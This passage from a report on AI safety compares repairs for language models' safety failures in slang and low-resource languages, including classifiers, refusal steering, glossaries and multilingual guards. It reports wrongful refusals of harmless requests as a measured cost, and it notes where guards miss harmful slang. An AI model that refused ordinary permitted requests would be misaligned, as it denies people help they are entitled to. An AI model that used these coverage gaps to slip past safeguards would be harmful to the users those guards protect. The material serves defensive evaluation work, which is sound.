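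The other defence was a classifier applied to the model's replies, which Atil and colleagues trained on replies from Qwen2.5 7B. Its F1 score was 0.89 on new replies from the same model. On other models' replies to the same kind of request, the best version scored 0.68. That version caught 89% of the bad replies, but 45% of its flags were false alarms. A developer who replaces the chat model may therefore have to retrain the classifier, even if users' language hasn't changed.

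*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes a classifier that uses a model's own activations to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The system adds an internal direction that promotes refusal if the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes that direction if it labels the prompt harmless. The classifier was trained on ten languages with plenty of data, and its threshold was then adjusted for each new language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

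Before the repair, the three models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.8% of harmless ones in six low-resource languages, a gap of about 34 points. The repair widened the gap to 54.5 points. It uses 64 examples, few enough for a small group of speakers to write, so it might suit slang. But if the classifier mistakes a harmful prompt for a harmless one, the mistake removes some of the model's existing protection. Such mistakes may be common when the two kinds of prompt look alike. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) finds that models' internal recognition of harm weakens in languages with less data when the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones.

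### Glossaries and people who know the slang

A developer can keep a glossary of current slang and use it as a block list, or look up unfamiliar words and give their definitions to a model. A longer block list is not always more accurate. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a larger English list missed fewer hateful messages (46%, down from 61%) but flagged more harmless ones (70%, up from 53%).

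Definitions can work better because the model can compare them with the rest of the message. They should help most when a message contains few other clues, since context alone let models recognise many of the opioid tweets with Pokémon names. But a definition can mislead a model if it is out of date or describes how another group uses the word.

How quickly a glossary loses its value depends on how fast the group changes its words. If a group replaced 5% of its terms every month, a complete glossary would cover

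0.95¹² ≈ 54%

of its current terms after a year. The 5% is invented. To measure the real rate, a developer could leave a glossary unchanged and test it each month on newly collected messages. The developer should also record how well the model does without the glossary, since it may understand many of the new terms from context.

Native speakers and young users can notice new terms early and explain who uses them and how. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's test, children did much better than professional moderators. The test favoured the children, but their lead was large enough to make their help worth trying. Young people could define expressions and check whether a filter misreads harmless messages, while adults write and review the harmful requests. The editors of the Hausa examples could skip material, and others reviewed their work. This work would need similar protections.

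Careful testing requires many cases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* estimates that about 200 cases per variety give an 80% chance of detecting that one variety has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless cases, and speakers would have to update the cases as the slang changed.

Lim and colleagues used Singaporean forum posts and a list of local terms to create training data. But they changed the training method and the data together and didn't test the model without the term list, so the list's separate benefit is unknown.

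### Which part of the problem each repair addresses

The fixes affect different factors that determine how likely a model is to give harmful help. Their side effects are hard to compare because the tests used different harmless prompts.

| Repair | Main factor it changes | Evidence on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data in the missing variety | Refusal once the model understands | 1.0% wrongful refusals in Singlish with harmless examples, 24% to 69% without |
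| SafeStyle | Refusal after fine-tuning on a style | General helpfulness largely preserved |
| Restating the request | Recognition of harm | Depends on how often the rewrite misreads slang |
| Making replies match reasoning | Refusal once the reasoning recognises harm | Wrongful refusals up by 0 to 2 points in English |
| Multilingual guards | Chance that the guard lets the exchange pass | Many false flags on harmless messages that resemble hate speech |
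| Definitions of slang | Understanding | Should help the model answer, but may also mislead it |

Giving a chat model definitions of slang is the one repair that can make it more dangerous by working as intended. In the earlier invented example, a model understood brand-new slang 10% of the time and gave harmful help with 3% of requests. If a glossary raised understanding to 90% and nothing else changed, harmful help would rise to 27%. If the model also learned to refuse all but 2% of the harmful requests it understood, harmful help would fall to 0.9%.

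Training a model to understand more language may involve a similar risk. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares several models and finds that AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen adapted to African languages, shows the most notable unsafe compliance in English. Better understanding may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on harmless text can itself weaken refusal, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. A developer who adds slang to a model's training or prompts should therefore retest refusal in both standard English and the slang.
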